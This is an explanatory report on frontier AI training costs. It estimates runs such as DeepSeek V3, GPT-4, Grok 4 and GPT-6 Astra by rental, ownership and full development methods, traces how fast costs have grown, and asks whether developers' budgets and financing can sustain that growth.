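The chips were H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 for the Chinese market. The number of hours is plausible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doing that much computation in those hours means running the chips at a third of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

DeepSeek-AI wrote that the $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, and buying the 2,048 chips would have cost tens of millions of dollars. Many commentators nevertheless took the figure as the whole cost of creating V3 and compared it with American companies' total spending, which was in the billions. It is fairer to compare V3's final training run with another model's. V3 needed about a twentieth of GPT-4's chip-hours, almost entirely because it used a sixth of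 the compute on chips three times as fast.

### Renting, owning and developing

The most thorough public study of training costs is by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, who priced models in three ways. The simplest uses cloud rental prices:

rental cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

This tends to be too high for developers that own their chips or have private deals. For those, Cottier and colleagues charge the run only for the value that the hardware loses while training is under way. They assume that hardware loses value as newer chips offer more performance per dollar, at 0.14 OOMs a year, so a chip is worth 72% of its purchase price after one year. For runs much shorter than a year, this gives:

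ownership cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 × ln(10). Electricity is extra.

The leaked figures for GPT-4, about 25,000 A100 chips for roughly 95 days, show how the method works. An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues multiply that by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers:

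purchase: 25,000 × $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $770 million

value per chip after 1.75 years: $30,600 × 0.57 ≈ $17,400

chip-hours: 25,000 × 95 × 24 = 57 million

ownership cost: $17,400 × 57 million ÷ 8,760 × 0.32 ≈ $36 million

Electricity averages 9% of the total in their data, which brings this to $40 million, the same as their published estimate. They estimate the purchase price at $800 million. The purchase price is useful for working out who can afford to enter the field, but the ownership cost is better for judging whether a particular model paid off.

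The third method covers the cost of all development. Cottier and colleagues multiply the compute of the final run by between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2, to allow for experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning. For GPT-4, this raises the hardware cost to $90 million. They then add the cost of staff. GPT-4 had 284 listed contributors. Under the study's median assumptions, each spent a fifth of their time on the model and a full-time employee cost $330,000 a year, so staff would cost about $19 million for each year of work.

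| Share of development cost | GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% |
| Research and engineering staff, including shares in the company | 29–49% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share of cost. It had 941 listed contributors and was trained on chips that Google designs itself and gets cheaply. Excluding company stock from staff pay lowers the range of staff shares across models to 19–33%. For the final training run alone, AI chips account for 44% of the cost on average, other server parts for 29% and the network for 17%.

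Only two models have enough published information to check the cost estimates. The OPT-175B team at Meta recorded costs of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate $1.5 million by the rental method and $0.7 million by the ownership method. For BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, they put the true cost of the final run at about $1.2 million. Their rental estimate is $2.0 million and their ownership estimate is $0.8 million. They consider ownership estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four for most chips, and a factor of five for Google's.

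### How fast costs have grown

| Analysis | Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 124 notable systems | 2009 to 2022 | 3.1× |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 25 unusually large systems | 2015 to 2022 | 1.6× |
| Cottier and colleagues, ownership | 41 in the top ten by compute | since 2016 | 2.4× |
| Cottier and colleagues, rental | 36 in the top ten by compute | since 2016 | 2.5× |
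| Epoch AI, 2026 | frontier models | to November 2026 | 3.5× |

The rental method gives costs about twice as high as the ownership method but nearly the same growth rate. The 90% interval for the 2.4× rate is 2.0× to 2.9×. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, a shorter analysis from the same year by Cottier and Rahman (2024), implies that costs for the largest models grow 2.8× a year.

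The first two rows come from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), an earlier study by Ben Cottier with a cruder method:

cost = training compute ÷ (chip speed per dollar × utilisation × hardware lifetime)

It assumed that every model's chips ran at 35% utilisation and lasted two years, and it counted only the cost of the chips. By this method, the most expensive training run up to mid-2022 was Google's Minerva, at $3.27 million. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero makes the cost trend for large systems less steep, as it did for the compute trend.

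Extending that line gave a cost of $80 million for a large system at the beginning of 2030, with a 90% interval of $6 million to $700 million. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million in 2025, so the central figure was far too low. Cottier also made a separate forecast, based partly on judgement, that the most expensive run in 2025 would cost $380 million, with an interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. This was close to the estimate for Grok 4.

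### From compute growth to cost growth

The 3.5× annual growth in training cost on Epoch AI's dashboard is close to the 3.4× that comes from dividing annual growth in compute (5×) by annual growth in performance per dollar (1.49×). The same calculation fits older data less well. Compute for the top ten models grew 4.2× a year from 2018 to 2024, and Cottier and colleagues assumed in their 2024 cost study that performance per dollar grew 1.38× a year (0.14 OOMs). Dividing the two gives cost growth of 3.0× a year, well above the 2.4× they measured. Part of the gap may come from Google's chips, whose cost outsiders have to guess. Without those chips, the measured rate is 2.9× or 3.0× (both figures appear in the paper). Another part may come from developers' switch to faster 16-bit arithmetic during those years, which increased the compute each dollar bought. The 1.38× rate misses this gain because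 it compares chips at 32-bit precision.

Performance per dollar also improves unevenly, which an annual average doesn't show. According to Epoch AI, it hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. If compute grows 5× a year, costs would rise 5× in a year when performance per dollar stays flat and 2.5× in a year when it doubles. A forecast for a single year should therefore start from the chips developers will be using that year.

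### Pricing a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A run as large as Grok 4's can be priced in three steps. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI gives $2 as the typical rent for an hour on one, with a range of $1.50 to $3. At 40% utilisation:

FLOP per chip-hour: 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸

chip-hours: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 347 million

cost: 347 million × $2 ≈ $690 million

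A cluster of 200,000 H100s would take 72 days to do this. The table changes one assumption at a time, then combines them.

| Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|
| Base case | $690 million |
| 30% utilisation | $930 million |
| 50% utilisation | $560 million |
| $1.50 an hour | $520 million |
| $3 an hour | $1.04 billion |
| 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation | $350 million |
| Cheapest combination | $210 million |
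| Most expensive combination | $1.39 billion |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of almost seven, even though each assumption is ordinary. The number format affects the result as much as the rental price does, and developers often don't disclose it. Any error in the compute estimate also produces a proportional error in the cost. Epoch AI's estimate of $500 million for Grok 4 is well within the range.

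Epoch AI based its GPT-4.5 estimate on the cluster instead of training compute, because the evidence about the cluster was better and included satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days, at the same rental prices as above. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. Using all the low values gives $130 million and using all the high values gives $1.2 billion, though the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes. Epoch AI's figures for this model don't quite agree. In the main text of its article on GPT-5, it uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining, but in a footnote it expects a cost only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million.

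### Whether a billion-dollar run has arrived

Cottier and colleagues extended their trend from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and concluded that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The ends of the interval for the growth rate give projected costs of $560 million and $2.3 billion. GPT-6 Astra, trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, is the natural model to test the projection against. OpenAI hasn't published the model's training cost, but there are several ways to estimate it.

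| Method | Estimated cost of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Grok 4's cost, with twice the compute and 14 months of cheaper chips | $630 million |
| Ownership, from the price of a data centre | $820 million |
| Rent at $2 per H100-hour, 40% utilisation | $1.39 billion |

The ownership estimate starts from the $38 billion up-front cost that Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives for a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre. At Colossus 2's density of 1.18 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, that is about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. GPT-6 Astra would have used about 79,000 H100-equivalents for a year, and the estimate applies the depreciation rule above to their up-front cost. The result is slightly too high for a strict comparison, because it includes buildings, which Cottier and colleagues leave out and which lose value more slowly than chips. The rental estimate is probably too high as well, because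 OpenAI used Blackwells, which offer more performance per dollar than H100s.

The trend of 2.4× a year had reached $860 million by September 2026, when OpenAI released the model. The forecast has therefore held up well, although the estimates are too rough to show whether any run has passed $1 billion. If the cost had grown 3.5× a year from GPT-4, it would already have reached $3.2 billion. The faster rate fits the most expensive runs less well, mainly because their compute grew only 3.0× a year.

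Industry insiders expected a billion-dollar run sooner. In an April 2024 interview that Cottier and colleagues cite, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. The estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 suggest that his prediction was at least a year too early.

### Why a company's bill is not the cost of a model

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about 4× a year. Forecasters rarely get audited or company-reported totals like these, and only 225 models in Epoch AI's database have a cost estimate, so forecasters may be tempted to use the company totals instead of estimates for individual models.

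But $10 billion would pay for Grok 4's final training run 20 times over. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on computing for research and training, and $2.7 billion on running its models for users. The $4.1 billion covers every experiment and every model in development, including models the company never releases.

A single training run can be a small part of a developer's spending on computing. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on computing to serve users. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5, its largest run of the period, is $390 million, or 8% of the research and development figure and 6% of the total. These shares are approximate because Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years.

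The share also changes over time, so a forecaster can't simply multiply a company's computing bill by 6%. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. The cost estimates for GPT-6 Astra are between 1% and 3% of that. From 2024 to 2026, OpenAI's computing bill rose more than sevenfold, while the cost of its largest training run rose perhaps two- to fourfold.

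The price of computing can also rise without any increase in the amount used. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The company says in its amended share prospectus, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, that short-term computing costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year deals. About half of the quarter's computing bill was at these higher prices. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the bill was $5.6 billion a quarter earlier. Because of the higher prices, Anthropic's computing capacity must have grown proportionally less than its bill.

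### Whether finance will limit growth

Financing probably won't bottleneck AI compute for the next year or two. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Separate companies, rather than Anthropic, borrow the money, buy the chips or build the data centres, and repay lenders from the rent that Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack pay. If the rent stops, Broadcom covers part of the lenders' losses on the chips, and Google covers part of their losses on the buildings. Both suppliers profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips.

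The interest rates show how lenders see the risk. Of the $34.5 billion for chips, $30 billion has Broadcom's support, and most of that pays 5.75%. The other $4.5 billion has no such support and pays 8.5%. Investors were willing to bet on Anthropic directly, but on a much smaller scale and at a higher price. (Broadcom's guarantee explains only part of the difference, because the supported lenders also get their money back first.)

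Leading AI developers bring in, hold and can raise far more money than a single training run costs. Epoch AI (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026). In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposes selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

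Anthropic has made even larger commitments, signing purchase agreements and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It can meet them only if revenue keeps rising steeply. Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, it would still grow to 4.7 times its size in a year, but revenue per dollar of computing fell from about $2.07 to $1.70.

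The companies that guarantee or build much of this capacity also have financial limits. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or sell shares to keep building. Investors have already become somewhat nervous. Shares in the AI cloud companies CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell more than 30% in October, according to Reuters figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Guarantees from suppliers would also help least in a slump in demand for AI, when they are most needed, because the slump would hurt Anthropic, Broadcom and Google together.

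The size of the economy limits longer projections. The table starts from $1 billion in September 2026 and shows what the largest training run would cost four years later, and the yearly computing budget its developer would need if the run took 2% or 20% of that budget.

| Cost growth per year | Largest run, September 2030 | Budget if the run is 2% of it | Budget if the run is 20% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
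| 2.4× | $33 billion | $1.7 trillion | $170 billion |
| 3.5× | $150 billion | $7.5 trillion | $750 billion |

Epoch AI estimates the whole industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year and argues that growth can't continue at recent rates for long unless the economy itself changes. The largest training run now gets about 2% of a developer's computing. If that share stayed the same, even the slower trend of 2.4× would require one company to spend more than the whole industry does now. Developers could sustain 2.4× by giving the largest run a much bigger share, which would leave less computing for customers and experiments. Sustaining 3.5× would require both the bigger share and a budget of $750 billion, which developers could support only if AI revenue were many times what it is today.

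The 2023 study also projected when a single training run would cost more than $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. If the trend for all systems continued, this would happen in 2032. Cottier's forecast, which assumed that growth would slow to 1.6× a year, was 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. Starting from $1 billion in September 2026, the cost would pass $233 billion in early 2031 if it grew 3.5× a year, in late 2032 at 2.4×, and in 2038 at 1.6×.
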